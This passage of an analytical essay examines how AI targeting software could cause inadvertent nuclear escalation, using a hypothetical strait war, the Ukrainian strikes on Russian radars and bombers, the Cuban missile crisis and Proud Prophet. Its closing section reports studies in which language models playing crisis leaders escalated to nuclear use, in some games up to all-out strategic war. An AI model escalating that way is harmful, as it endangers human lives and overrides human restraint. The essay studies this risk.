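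Shared command posts are harder for outsiders to identify. Some Chinese missile bases are responsible for both nuclear and conventional brigades, which suggests that the two may share communications. According to the Luxembourg Forum's *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation*, the Pentagon first acknowledged in 2019 that attacks on command centres for China's conventional missiles could inadvertently degrade its nuclear command.

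### One strike on a shared command post

In the strait, a bunker near the coast directs six anti-ship missile batteries. It also relays orders through a buried cable to a nuclear missile brigade inland. The software's file on the bunker contains intercepted radio traffic with the batteries and pictures of their officers' vehicles. The cable gives off no radio signal, so it isn't in the file. The software ranks the bunker as the top target because one missile could stop all six batteries from working together. An officer approves the strike, and soon after the missile hits, the batteries stop coordinating their fire, as the staff intended.

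The opponent's leaders lose contact with their nuclear brigade. They know what the bunker that was hit was used for, but they can't see the file that led to the strike, so they have to infer the attacker's intent from their own sensor data.

| What the leaders see | If the target was the anti-ship force | If an attack on nuclear forces has begun | If the strike was a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A direct hit on the bunker | Fits | Fits | Possible, if the attacker misidentified it |
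| A conventional explosion | Fits | Fits, since cutting a link needs no nuclear weapon | Fits |
| Two coastal radars lost the day before | Fits | Fits | Needs a separate explanation |
| More bombers in the air than usual | Fits, if another raid is coming | Fits | Has no bearing |
| No damage to nuclear launchers | Fits | Fits, if they are next | Fits |

The table is consistent with either kind of deliberate attack. Better sensors would show the leaders the damage more accurately, but both explanations would still be possible.

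They can still judge which is more likely. Suppose that before the strike they saw a 2% chance that the other side was preparing to destroy their nuclear forces. If they think the loss of the bunker is three times as likely under such a plan as in a purely conventional campaign, the chance rises to about 6%. If the extra bombers are also twice as likely under such a plan, it rises to about 11%. A purely conventional campaign is still about eight times as likely.

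Waiting may still look dangerous, because the next strike could cut the remaining line to the brigade. The leaders might then be unable to order its missiles to move, let alone fire. The table uses invented numbers for the harm from three choices, with the loss of the nuclear force in a surprise attack set at 100.

| Choice | Cost if the campaign is conventional | Cost if an attack on nuclear forces has begun | Average cost at 6% | Average cost at 11% |
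|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 | 6 | 11 |
| Disperse the launchers | 5 | 40 | 7 | 9 |
| Fire nuclear weapons first | 90 | 80 | 89 | 89 |

If the probability of a real attack is 6%, waiting is the best choice. Above about 8%, dispersal is better, so the report of extra bombers is enough for the leaders to send the launchers out of their garrison. Firing first is never best with these numbers, because it brings nuclear retaliation whichever explanation is true. Even if the leaders thought that one nuclear shot would probably halt a real attack, and that the loss in that case would be only 30, they would need to be about 89% sure the attack was real before firing was better than dispersal.

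The strait commander's drones now see the dispersing missile launchers drive out of a garrison at night, and the software may misclassify them as anti-ship reinforcements that will soon be out of reach. If an officer approves a strike on them, the coastal state's leaders will have much stronger evidence of an attack on their nuclear forces. If the strike is 20 times as likely with a plan to disarm them as without one, their estimate of the probability that there is such a plan rises from 11% to 71%. Most of that increase in suspicion would come from two strikes on targets the staff believed were conventional.

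### Would a leader really fire first?

Even 71% is too low for firing first to make sense in this example, which supports the most forceful critics of Posen and Acton. In *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, Kroenig and Massa (2021) argue that writers on inadvertent escalation rarely explain why a leader under conventional attack would choose to start a nuclear war. The usual explanation is "use it or lose it", which Kroenig and Massa call a false dilemma because the leader could also surrender, negotiate, retaliate with conventional weapons, send submarines to sea or put forces on alert. Using nuclear weapons against a country that can retaliate would invite the attack the leader feared.

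They reject the idea of a small nuclear strike for similar reasons. One or two explosions frighten an opponent mainly because more could follow, and a state whose remaining weapons are vulnerable can't convincingly threaten further strikes.

This is a strong case against the idea that damage to a nuclear force leads automatically to nuclear use. It is weaker against the escalation that Acton and colleagues fear, which often begins with a step short of nuclear use. Kroenig and Massa count nuclear alerts and veiled threats among the safer alternatives, but Acton and colleagues think an opponent could misread them. Kroenig and Massa also accept that alerts and pre-delegation might raise the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion. They allow that a leader facing an invasion with nothing left to lose might use nuclear weapons, though they treat this as a different theory.

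They also object that most governments would have too little time to react. A bomber flying at 1,000 km an hour and detected 100 km away would arrive in about six minutes, before most governments could identify it, make a decision and launch. This is a good reason to doubt that a state would fire at an approaching aircraft just because it might carry a nuclear weapon. It doesn't apply once a command post has been destroyed, because the leaders may then have hours to consider what to do next.

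Kroenig and Massa also argue that entanglement may prevent war. Dual-capable launchers make a disarming strike harder by giving an attacker more targets, and the attacker may also leave shared systems alone for fear of escalation. China may place nuclear and conventional missiles together for this purpose. But this kind of deterrence works only if the attacker knows that a system is shared. The strait staff had no reason to avoid striking the bunker, because nothing in the file connected it to nuclear weapons.

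Kroenig and Massa's historical cases all ended without nuclear use. American bombers of a type that could carry nuclear weapons fought Soviet pilots in the Korean War. India flew nuclear-capable Mirage 2000s against Pakistani forces in 1999. In 1991 the United States and its allies wrecked much of Iraq's command system, and Saddam Hussein did not use chemical weapons. These cases show that leaders don't always panic when a dual-capable aircraft appears, but they don't test the most dangerous situation. Kroenig and Massa acknowledge that there has been no large war between nuclear powers, and no case in which dual-capable forces could plausibly have disarmed an opponent.

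### How AI could threaten second-strike forces

The coastal state's leaders began with a 2% suspicion. They would begin with a higher one if they thought the other side could find and destroy their nuclear forces, and AI may make that more believable.

A mobile missile survives by moving before an enemy that has spotted it can attack. To find it reliably, an attacker needs continuous surveillance and a good understanding of its unit's habits. Klare and Liang, in their Arms Control Association paper, expect swarms of reconnaissance drones to help with the surveillance and software to combine the drones' data with radar, satellite and electronic data. The software might detect, for example, that a fuel truck always visits the same crossroads a few hours before the launchers arrive. Klare and Liang think that mobile launchers could become vulnerable sooner than missile submarines, because sensors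 for detecting submarines were still immature when they wrote in 2024.

The effect depends heavily on how many launchers the defender has. Suppose an attacker has an independent 50% chance of destroying each mobile launcher. It would destroy a force of 20 about once in a million attempts. If AI raised the chance to 95%, it would destroy all 20 about 36% of the time. But even at 95%, it would destroy a force of 200 only about once in 30,000 attempts, and ten launchers would survive on average.

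Having many launchers gives less protection if they share a weakness. If all 200 follow the same routine and a program learns it, the attacker may find nearly all of them at once. Having different kinds of weapon helps, because a program that has learned how fuel trucks move can't use that to find a submarine. If the state with 20 launchers also had two submarines at sea, each with a 10% chance of being caught, the chance of losing everything would fall from 36% to about 0.4%.

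SIPRI reaches a similar conclusion without calculations. An attacker still needs a large number of weapons to destroy hardened and scattered targets, so large, varied arsenals will probably remain fairly secure, while smaller ones may become more vulnerable. SIPRI adds that fear of increasingly autonomous American conventional weapons is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up.

A leader may also fear that an opponent's technology is more capable than it is, because satellites can count missiles but can't measure how well tracking software works. Klare and Liang suggest that if a military power showed in an exercise or a regional war that its swarms could hunt down missile launchers, a rival might put more warheads on missiles it could launch on warning of an attack. That would protect the rival's ability to retaliate but leave it less time to discover that a warning was false.

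In a crisis, a defender who finds autonomous drones deep inside its territory may be unable to tell whether they were sent to watch or to attack. A faulty algorithm could also make a drone hit a nuclear launcher that nobody had chosen as a target. At sea, Acton and colleagues expect commanders to take greater risks with uncrewed underwater vehicles because no crew would die if one were lost. The defender may be unable to tell whether these vehicles are hunting attack submarines or missile submarines, the same problem Posen found on NATO's northern flank.

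### Ukraine's strikes on Russian radars and bombers

Ukraine has attacked both Russia's early-warning radars and aircraft that can deliver its nuclear weapons. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024) reports that Ukrainian drones struck a radar site at Armavir, in southern Russia, on 22 May 2024 and damaged at least one of its two radars. A few days later, Ukraine targeted a radar at Orsk, about 1,500 km from Ukrainian-held territory. Satellite pictures showed signs of fire around the site but no damage to the radar.

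A Ukrainian intelligence source said that the radars monitored Ukrainian forces in the south of the country. Acton (2024), in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, found this partly plausible for the radar at Armavir, which could probably detect some American-supplied ballistic missiles fired towards Crimea. But those missiles were already getting through Russian defences while the radar was working. The radar at Orsk was too far away to help Russia in Ukraine. Both strikes therefore offered little military benefit, yet they damaged, or tried to damage, a system built to detect an American nuclear attack.

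Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow up with, but Russian officials could suspect that the United States was behind the strikes. Dmitry Rogozin, a former deputy prime minister, said publicly that the United States might have known about the strikes or even directed them. In fact, the United States complained to Ukraine about them. It had restricted how Ukraine could use American weapons, but Ukraine used its own. One government's limits may not restrain an ally with different interests, even though an opponent may hold both governments responsible for what the ally does.

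On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases in Operation Spider's Web. Stanford FSI's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* describes how Ukraine's security services smuggled small drones into Russia in cargo trucks and launched them near the airfields through the Russian mobile phone network. Ukrainian sources said the drones hit 41 aircraft and destroyed at least 13, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* Some of the damaged aircraft reportedly served nuclear command and control. Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* calculates that losing about 20 strategic bombers would shrink the fleet by at least 18%.

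AI had a limited role in Operation Spider's Web. Ukraine's security service said some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route, but Janes, a defence publisher, thought human operators probably steered the final approach to specific targets. Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) identifies the navigation software as ArduPilot, an old open-source autopilot popular with hobbyists. Reports suggest that Ukraine trained recognition software on old Russian aircraft in museums so the drones could hit weak spots. CFR's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web Shows Future Drone Warfare* points out that AI in such drones often means simple algorithms trained on narrow data.

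The evidence that AI played a role is weaker for the radar attacks. SIPRI describes the drones as AI-enabled, but neither Liang nor Acton mentions AI in their accounts. Nothing suggests that software chose the radars or the bomber bases as targets. The attacks are therefore useful evidence of how a nuclear power reacts to such strikes, but not of AI causing decoupling.

### Why Russia did not use nuclear weapons

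Russia's published policy gave it grounds to threaten a nuclear response. The policy in force in May 2024 already allowed for nuclear use after a conventional attack on Russia's nuclear command system. The current version, which Putin signed on 19 November 2024, has conditions on critical infrastructure and conventional aggression. It also allows for nuclear use if Russia has reliable information about a "massive launch of aerospace attack assets" that cross its border, as USCC's *The Kremlin's Nuclear Rhetoric Failed* quotes it. These assets include drones.

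Read literally, the clause on aerospace attack did not cover Spider's Web, because the drones took off inside Russia, but the clause on critical infrastructure might have covered it. Russia's response followed neither reading. After the radar strikes, a deputy foreign minister warned of an "asymmetrical response". After Spider's Web, Putin told Trump he felt compelled to retaliate but gave no explicit nuclear warning, according to National Security Journal. Acton had advised taking the policy "seriously rather than literally", because nuclear use would have been out of proportion to the damage. Planning software that treated the published text as Russia's real threshold would have predicted Russia's responses badly in both episodes.

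Several things probably made restraint easier. Russia's warning system has some redundancy, so losing one radar did not blind it. The bombers matter less to Russian retaliation than missiles and submarines do, and the Polish research institute PISM calls them the weakest part of Russia's strategic forces. Russia had also been using them for conventional raids on Ukraine, so its leaders could see an obvious conventional reason for the attack. A Carnegie Endowment commentary argues that the bombers have in practice become conventional weapons, and says that since 1963 they have carried nuclear weapons on patrol only between January 1985 and April 1987.

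The Atlantic Council generalized from Spider's Web, calling the expected pressure to escalate "empirically unsupported". The attacks show that strikes on nuclear-related targets don't always lead to nuclear use, but they are much weaker evidence against a small risk. If each of the two episodes had carried a 10% chance of a nuclear response, there would still have been an 81% chance that neither led to one. We also can't tell from the absence of a nuclear explosion whether Russian leaders considered raising their nuclear alert, or how close they came to doing so.

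Open Nuclear Network's *Beyond Borders, Below Thresholds* warns that Kyiv might conclude from Russia's restraint that it could safely attack bases for intercontinental missiles or missile submarines, which are more central to Russia's nuclear forces than bombers are. Software that learned from the same two episodes could make a similar error if it put bombers, warning radars and missile submarines in one category and recorded that attacks on such targets are safe. It also could not learn much from those episodes about an attack by the United States, which, unlike Ukraine, could follow a conventional strike with a nuclear one. The 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan is closer in that respect, because both sides had nuclear weapons.

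## From limited nuclear use to a strategic exchange

Suppose the fighting in the strait gets worse. The coastal state has lost two radars, a command bunker and some of its dispersing launchers, and its leaders see a 71% chance that the other side means to disarm them. They threaten to launch a nuclear missile from a tunnel complex. The strait commander's staff proposes to destroy the complex first with a low-yield nuclear bomb.

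The table shows one route from that proposal to a strategic exchange. Leaders could stop at any step or skip several at once.

| Step | What AI might do | Who could stop the sequence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Rank the nuclear option above the conventional ones | The commander, by not requesting the weapon | Inference from conventional targeting |
| Release | Draft the options and the briefing | The president, by refusing | Documented procedure, but AI's part is inference |
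| Detonation | Plan the route and timing | The president, by recalling the aircraft | Weapon effects known from tests |
| Opponent's assessment | Identify the explosion, predict the next one | The opponent's leaders, by waiting for a message | Inference |
| Opponent's reply | Propose targets of similar value | The same leaders, by holding fire or replying with conventional weapons | Inference and war games |
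| Damage to communications | Reroute messages, fill gaps with predictions | Either side, by sparing the other's command links | Tests for the physics, inference for a war |
| Rapid retargeting | Find launchers that have moved and reassign weapons | The president, by barring new nuclear targets | Conventional practice, inference for nuclear use |
| Strategic alert | Interpret the other side's movements as preparation | Either leader, by delaying visible steps or explaining them | Past alerts, none after a nuclear strike |
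| Pressure to strike first | Estimate how many weapons would survive | Either leader, by accepting a ceasefire or absorbing a strike | Theory |

The eight steps after the recommendation are not independent, because one failure can raise the odds of several later steps. Leaders who have lost contact with their forces, for example, are more likely to misjudge the next explosion, put missiles on alert and fear a first strike. Treating the steps as independent can therefore make the whole sequence look less likely than it is. If each step had an 80% chance, that calculation would put the chance of the whole sequence at about 17%. At 50% per step, it would be about 0.4%.

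### From the proposal to the last decision

Software that ranks options by the chance of destroying the tunnel complex will put the nuclear bomb ahead of a conventional missile. The commander can still decide not to request it. Once a request reaches the president, the decision is political again, but by then the staff and its software will probably have narrowed the options.

The bomb then explodes on the coastal state's territory. Americans might call this theatre use, but to the coastal state's leaders it is a nuclear attack on their homeland, and so already half of a strategic exchange. They could retaliate against the fleet at sea, a base in a neighbouring country or the American homeland. Striking the American homeland would most closely match the attack on their own, but Washington would almost certainly regard it as a huge escalation.

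The leaders can use their sensors to estimate how powerful the explosion was, but not to determine whether more will follow. If they think a nuclear strike on the complex is three times as likely under a plan to disarm them as under a plan to stop one launch, the probability they assign to a disarming plan rises from 71% to about 88%.

That matters because they have already dispersed the launchers, which was their safest choice. With the invented losses from the bunker example, firing has a lower expected loss than waiting once the leaders are more than about 82% sure that an attack is real. But if they also have submarines at sea that would survive, so that waiting during a real attack leads to a loss of 60 instead of 100, waiting is better no matter how sure they are. The pressure to strike first depends much more on whether they trust their second-strike force than on how alarming the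 latest explosion looks.

Damage to communications would make all of this harder. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 km above the Pacific. The electromagnetic pulse put out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 km away, and the radiation damaged several satellites. A high-altitude reply could have similar effects, though the first strike in this example, a small bomb near the ground, would have much more local ones. Desmond Ball, an Australian strategist, argued in *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* (1981) that command systems were so vulnerable that leaders would lose control of a nuclear war fairly early. Both sides have since replaced much of that equipment, and software can now reroute messages around a broken link. But software that loses contact can also keep working from the last guidance it received, which may no longer be what the president wants.

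Retargeting adds another reason to hurry, because the area a moving launcher might be in grows with the square of the delay. A launcher that leaves its garrison at 40 km an hour could be anywhere within about 7 km after ten minutes, an area of about 140 square kilometres, and within 20 km after half an hour, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If a weapon destroys launchers within 2 km of the explosion, covering the whole area would take about 11 weapons after ten minutes and 100 after half an hour. Software that finds the launcher could therefore prevent many explosions. It could also lead the coastal state to believe that its remaining launchers will be destroyed within the day.

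Strategic alerts have a better historical record than the other late steps. The United States raised its nuclear alert level during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the Middle East war of 1973, and neither alert led to an attack. However, leaders in those crises were not responding to a nuclear strike.

AI could affect the last steps to a strategic exchange by filtering out signals of restraint. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, argues that a leader in a nuclear crisis has to signal both resolve on the issue and willingness to hold fire for now. The second signal is subtle, and people or programs working at speed may miss it. Johnson adds that leaders tend to overrate their control of events and to see the opponent as more centralised and disciplined than it is. They may then mistake a stray launch by one brigade for national policy. Johnson concedes that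 such arguments are mostly deductive, because there is little evidence on nuclear escalation or how wars end.

### Destroying a target and persuading an opponent

The strike on the tunnel complex could be judged by whether the bomb destroyed the complex or by whether the coastal state's leaders stop fighting, but damage expectancy covers only the destruction.

In the earlier example, one weapon had about a 58% chance of success and two had about 83%. Suppose the leaders would stop 40% of the time after one explosion and 30% of the time after two, because the second convinces them that more are coming whatever they do. Suppose also that their decision doesn't depend on whether the tunnel collapses. Adding the second weapon then raises the military score by 25 percentage points but lowers the chance of ending the war by 10 points.

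Satellite images can show whether a nuclear strike hit its target, but not whether it made the enemy's leaders more likely to stop fighting. A strike that misses might frighten them into a ceasefire, while one that hits might kill the only general who could have ordered one. To stop, the leaders have to believe that continuing will bring more strikes and that stopping won't. They also need to be able to reach their own forces and to survive politically at home.

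A program could try to predict the second measure directly. *AI In The Line Of Fire*, an essay on ethics and nuclear targeting, opens with a fictional system called Prometheus that advises a president to detonate a tactical nuclear weapon undersea as a demonstration. Prometheus gives the strike a 73.7% "projected deterrence effectiveness" and a 14.2% risk of escalation. The essay uses the scene to argue for transparency, training and human values in such systems.

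No one could check these figures, and the record can't support giving them to a decimal place, because there are no similar strikes to count. The only nuclear attacks in history, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, hit a country that had no nuclear weapons and was already losing the war.

Prometheus's 73.7% figure also lacks a comparison with the chance of success without the strike, so the president can't tell how much the strike would help. If a blockade or a telephone call would make the opponent back down 65% of the time, the strike would improve the president's chances by less than nine percentage points. It would also carry an estimated 14.2% risk of escalation, and that estimate may be wrong.

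A current language model might raise the missing comparison unprompted and predict the opponent's reaction better than many human advisers. But its forecast would still be about people in a situation no one has ever faced, and testing the software successfully against tunnels, ships or radars wouldn't make that forecast more reliable.

### The American review of 2026

The Pentagon's current review is partly meant to give presidents options for this situation. Colby, the under secretary for policy, told a STRATCOM conference in August that the review covered guidance on how the United States would use nuclear weapons, not its full nuclear posture. He said it was "not designed to be a public-facing review" (*Remarks by Under Secretary of War for Policy Elbridge Colby*, 2026). He also said that nuclear plans should fit the interests at stake and the risks the country is rationally willing to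 run for them.

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026) reports that Colby worried less about a mass attack on the United States than about a regional war in which someone uses nuclear weapons locally and the fighting escalates. Correll spoke of "escalation maneuver", which covers everything from non-kinetic tools and conventional weapons to a limited nuclear exchange and beyond. Liang quotes Colby as hoping only for limited options that "stand the chance of favorably managing escalation".

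According to an NBC News report summarised by Liang, the review would also give less weight to damage limitation, the mission of destroying enough of an enemy's nuclear forces to prevent effective retaliation. People who favour theatre weapons disagree about this mission. Some think a limited strike is credible only if the United States would also win at every higher level, leaving the enemy no good reply. Colby said that since both the United States and China have nuclear weapons, neither can absolutely dominate. If so, a limited American strike has to work against an opponent that can always escalate further.

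Later in August, Colby denied that the aim was to put more emphasis on theatre-range weapons. According to Calea Europeană's *Pentagon*, a Romanian report of the briefing, he said that crossing the nuclear threshold matters most, whatever the weapon's range, and that he expected no radical changes. His denial does not rule out new options, since a president can also conduct a limited strike with a long-range missile. *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026) reports that in September Colby told the Senate, in testimony for a closed hearing, that the Pentagon was increasing the president's options for deterring or responding to a nuclear contingency.

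The Pentagon had not announced a final outcome of the review by early December 2026. On 24 November two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley, asked for a classified briefing on it and for answers by 15 December, according to Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration’s tactical nuclear plans*. By law, the executive branch must send Congress a summary of changes to the employment guidance 60 days before they take effect, but the public may never see the details. Separately, the Senate Armed Services Committee recommended two new theatre nuclear weapons in its draft defence bill in June, according to *U.S. Congress Committees Seek New Nuclear Systems* (2026).

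### The case for theatre options

Supporters share Colby's worry that a president with only catastrophic options might use none of them. *Back to the Future* (Wirtz and Larsen, 2026) calls this being "self-deterred". It adds that American long-range missiles might have to fly over other nuclear-armed states to reach a regional target, which those states could find highly provocative. The United States removed nearly all its theatre weapons from its ships and army units after 1991. Wirtz and Larsen think it now needs some again, but doesn't need to match every Russian or Chinese one.

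*The Nuclear Force of Necessity* (Peters and Glickman, 2026), a Heritage Foundation paper, applies the argument to Taiwan. It argues that Chinese leaders might start a conventional invasion because they think a limited nuclear strike could rescue it if it failed. If the United States could credibly respond in kind, they could no longer count on such a strike and might not invade at all. According to CSIS's *Trump’s New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control*, the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear posture review similarly claimed that low-yield options would raise the nuclear threshold.

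This is a serious argument, and Cold War history doesn't refute it. NATO and the Soviet Union both had thousands of theatre weapons and never used one. But several other things could explain that peace, including caution about any war between nuclear powers.

Peters and Glickman say there is "no guarantee that central deterrence will hold after regional nuclear employment", but they assume that fear of a strategic exchange will exert some restraint. Leaders on both sides would have overwhelming reasons to stop before their cities were destroyed. A state that has made one strike for a narrow purpose can also say so publicly and spare the opponent's capital and command links. These restraints may fail, but escalation to all-out war is not certain. A president who believed that any nuclear use inevitably led to all-out war would have no reason to look for a smaller response to a single nuclear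 explosion at sea.

### The case that limits would fail

The same paper contains a good reason to doubt that limits would hold. Peters and Glickman point out that an enemy who fires a small nuclear weapon may have expected and accepted a reply of about the same size. To restore deterrence, they argue, the United States may have to exceed what the enemy had accepted, preferably with surprise. If the enemy follows the same advice, its next strike also has to exceed what Washington expected, and each side could believe that its own reply will end the war.

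They also want theatre weapons to be ready at extremely short notice, since an enemy might otherwise win before the reply arrived. That leaves less time to find out whether the first explosion was deliberate, or whether whoever caused it already wants to stop. And they want the enemy to be unsure which attack submarines carry nuclear missiles. Correll likewise values ambiguity about what is in the region. This uncertainty may make an enemy more cautious before a war, but it adds to the dangers of entanglement during one.

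Critics add that the opponent may care more about the war than Americans do. Colby accepts this, warning in *The Logic of America's Defense Strategy* (2026) that an opponent fighting close to home may see its prestige, security and political survival at stake. Such an opponent would be hard to persuade with a limited strike because it has more to lose by backing down.

Senators Markey and Merkley told the Pentagon in a letter that lower-yield nuclear weapons would increase the risk of catastrophe because leaders might see them as more usable (quoted in Common Dreams, *Democratic Senators Urge Hegseth to Dump 'Tactical' Nuclear Weapons Strategy*). Supporters agree that these weapons are more usable but see that as their main advantage, because a threat that nobody would carry out has no deterrent effect.

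Supporters of new theatre options talk mainly about lowering the chance that the coastal state uses a nuclear weapon first, while critics talk mainly about raising the chance that the president does. Nobody has measured either effect, and the total risk of a strategic exchange depends on both. Suppose that in a given war the coastal state has a 10% chance of first use and the president has a 1% chance, and that half of all first uses lead to a strategic exchange. The total risk of an exchange is then 5.5%. If new options cut the coastal state's chance to 6% and raise the president's to 4%, the total risk falls to 5%. If they raise the president's chance to 6% instead, the total risk rises to 6%.

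The share of first uses that escalate, assumed here to be half, may also change. Better communications and a clearly bounded plan could lower it, while faster retargeting and attacks on shared command posts could raise it. AI might raise or lower it. It would be a mistake to buy theatre options expecting them to deter, and then connect them to targeting software that makes a limited strike harder to keep limited.

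### Cuba, October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis is the best-documented case of theatre nuclear weapons in a confrontation between nuclear powers. The Soviet Union had sent Cuba medium-range missiles, which American aircraft photographed, and roughly 100 warheads for coastal cruise missiles, short-range Luna rockets and bombers. American analysts saw a Luna launcher but had no proof of warheads for it. They also thought about 10,000 Soviet troops were on the island, when there were more than 40,000.

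On 27 October the Joint Chiefs recommended air strikes followed by an invasion. Their file had the same kind of gap as the strait commander's, because it left out the weapons most likely to start a nuclear war on the beaches. Michael Dobbs found in *One Minute to Midnight* (2008) that Soviet troops had moved nuclear cruise missiles to within about 15 miles of the American base at Guantánamo. McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, learned only decades later that theatre warheads had been in Cuba.

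Accounts conflict on whether the Soviet commander in Cuba, General Issa Pliyev, could have fired them without Moscow's approval. General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the deployment, said at a conference in Havana in 1992 that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had authorised Pliyev to use the Luna rockets if the Americans invaded and he couldn't reach Moscow. The historian Mark Kramer disputed in 1993 that Pliyev held any such authority during the crisis. The documents suggest that Moscow considered granting it in advance, then decided against it. The defence ministry drafted a written authorisation in September, but no signed copy has emerged. On 22 October Moscow told Pliyev to prepare to resist an invasion without nuclear weapons, and on 27 October it expressly forbade him to use them without its approval.

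So political control over the nuclear weapons tightened as the danger grew. That control might not have survived an invasion, when Soviet troops would have been under bombardment and might have lost radio contact with Moscow. Historians generally believe the warheads had no locks to stop local officers from using them.

On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba used conventional weapons against Moscow's wishes. Two generals who couldn't find their commander, Pliyev, ordered an air-defence unit to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane, killing its pilot. Kennedy's advisers had earlier agreed that the United States would attack the missile site responsible if this happened, but Kennedy held back. A program that carried out the agreed rule would have struck the site within minutes.

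The same afternoon and evening, American destroyers in the Atlantic were trying to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to surface, and dropped practice depth charges as a signal. McNamara had explained the procedure to Kennedy three days earlier, and Washington had sent Moscow a description, but the description apparently never reached the crew. The Americans didn't know that B-59 carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead of roughly 10 kilotons.

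Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on board, later said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, exhausted and out of contact with Moscow, thought a war might already have started and ordered the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo. According to Orlov, Savitsky calmed down after talking to the political officer and to Vasily Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, who happened to be aboard, and the submarine surfaced. The historian Svetlana Savranskaya examined this account alongside those of other submariners in a 2005 article, *New Sources on the Role of Soviet Submarines in the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Some of Orlov's colleagues doubted his account, and they disagreed about the instructions for using the torpedo. Some recalled that only Moscow could authorise its use, others that an admiral had told them before they sailed to use it if the Americans holed their hull.

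Arkhipov's own account, which the National Security Archive published in 2022, places the most dangerous moment after the submarine surfaced. American aircraft flew low overhead with searchlights and fired past it, and the blinded captain could have mistaken this for an attack and dived to fight. This evidence does not clearly support the popular story that Arkhipov cast the deciding vote among three officers. The accounts agree that the crew had a nuclear weapon and poor contact with Moscow, and that the American signals could look like an attack.

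Everyone in the American chain of command followed an approved procedure that the president had discussed, but none of them knew that B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo, which made the procedure so dangerous. The incident is therefore good evidence that a local action can create a risk of nuclear use without a leader's decision. It is much weaker evidence about what would have happened after a torpedo was fired. Kennedy might have treated the loss of a ship as an act of war or as one captain's error, and he could have had trouble finding out which it was.

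### Proud Prophet, June 1983

The Cuban missile crisis ended without nuclear use, so evidence of what might follow such use has to come from war games. One of the best known is Proud Prophet, which the Pentagon ran in June 1983 to simulate a war between NATO and the Soviet bloc. Paul Bracken, a political scientist who took part, writes in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012) that the game used actual American war plans, and that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, secretly made decisions in it.

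As NATO began to lose the conventional war, the NATO team launched limited nuclear strikes, expecting the Soviet leaders to recognise the danger and accept a ceasefire. The Americans playing the Soviet side took the strikes as an attack on the nation and replied with a massive salvo. The United States answered in kind. Bracken puts the deaths from the first exchanges at half a billion, with at least as many to follow from radiation and starvation. In his view the players were faithfully carrying out the existing strategy, not acting recklessly. Few people outside a small circle of specialists had examined that strategy.

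Bracken's explanation makes the game an example of a different kind of decoupling from B-59. Senior officials were in charge throughout, and the strikes probably did what the planners intended to their targets, but the strategy failed because it assumed a particular reaction from the other side. Political control at the moment of release doesn't help much if the plan rests on a bad prediction.

Public evidence about the game is limited. The Pentagon has released the official report only with heavy deletions, so outsiders rely largely on Bracken's account of how and why the war escalated. Popular retellings, such as Annie Jacobsen's *Nuclear War* (2024), present the exercise as showing that nuclear war ends in total destruction however it begins. Bracken's account supports a narrower conclusion, because the game involved one group of players using the plans of 1983, with Americans guessing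 how Soviet leaders would think.

Other games suggest restraint, at least before the first nuclear explosion. Reid Pauly, a political scientist, studied records of Cold War games for *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) and found that senior American players were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons at all. Players know that nobody will die in a game, which may make them bolder than real leaders or more willing to escalate out of curiosity. Games played by language models have the same problem, because the models face no real losses either.

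## What simulations with AI models show

Human war games are slow and expensive, so organisers often run them only once or twice. Language models can play the same crisis hundreds of times, which lets researchers count outcomes and change one condition at a time.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early series of simulations. In each simulation, one model played all eight invented nations, which spent 14 simulated days choosing among 27 actions, from diplomatic visits to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated to some degree, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are long out of date. Later researchers have set newer models against each other, repeated the same question to check whether the answer changes, and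 tested whether better instructions reduce escalation. The rate of nuclear use depends so much on the set-up that no single figure describes how a model would behave.

### Payne's crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. The powers loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, which the models knew about.

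Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 actions described in words. Payne gave each action a hidden score, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each of four thresholds. A game that a model played against itself counts twice for that model, once for each side.

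| Threshold | Score | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 | Games in which either side reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 125 or more | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Theatre nuclear use | 450 or more | 86% | 79% | 64% | 95% |
| Strategic nuclear threat | 850 or more | 64% | 29% | 36% | 76% |
| All-out strategic war | 1,000 | 0% | 7% | 14% | Three occasions |

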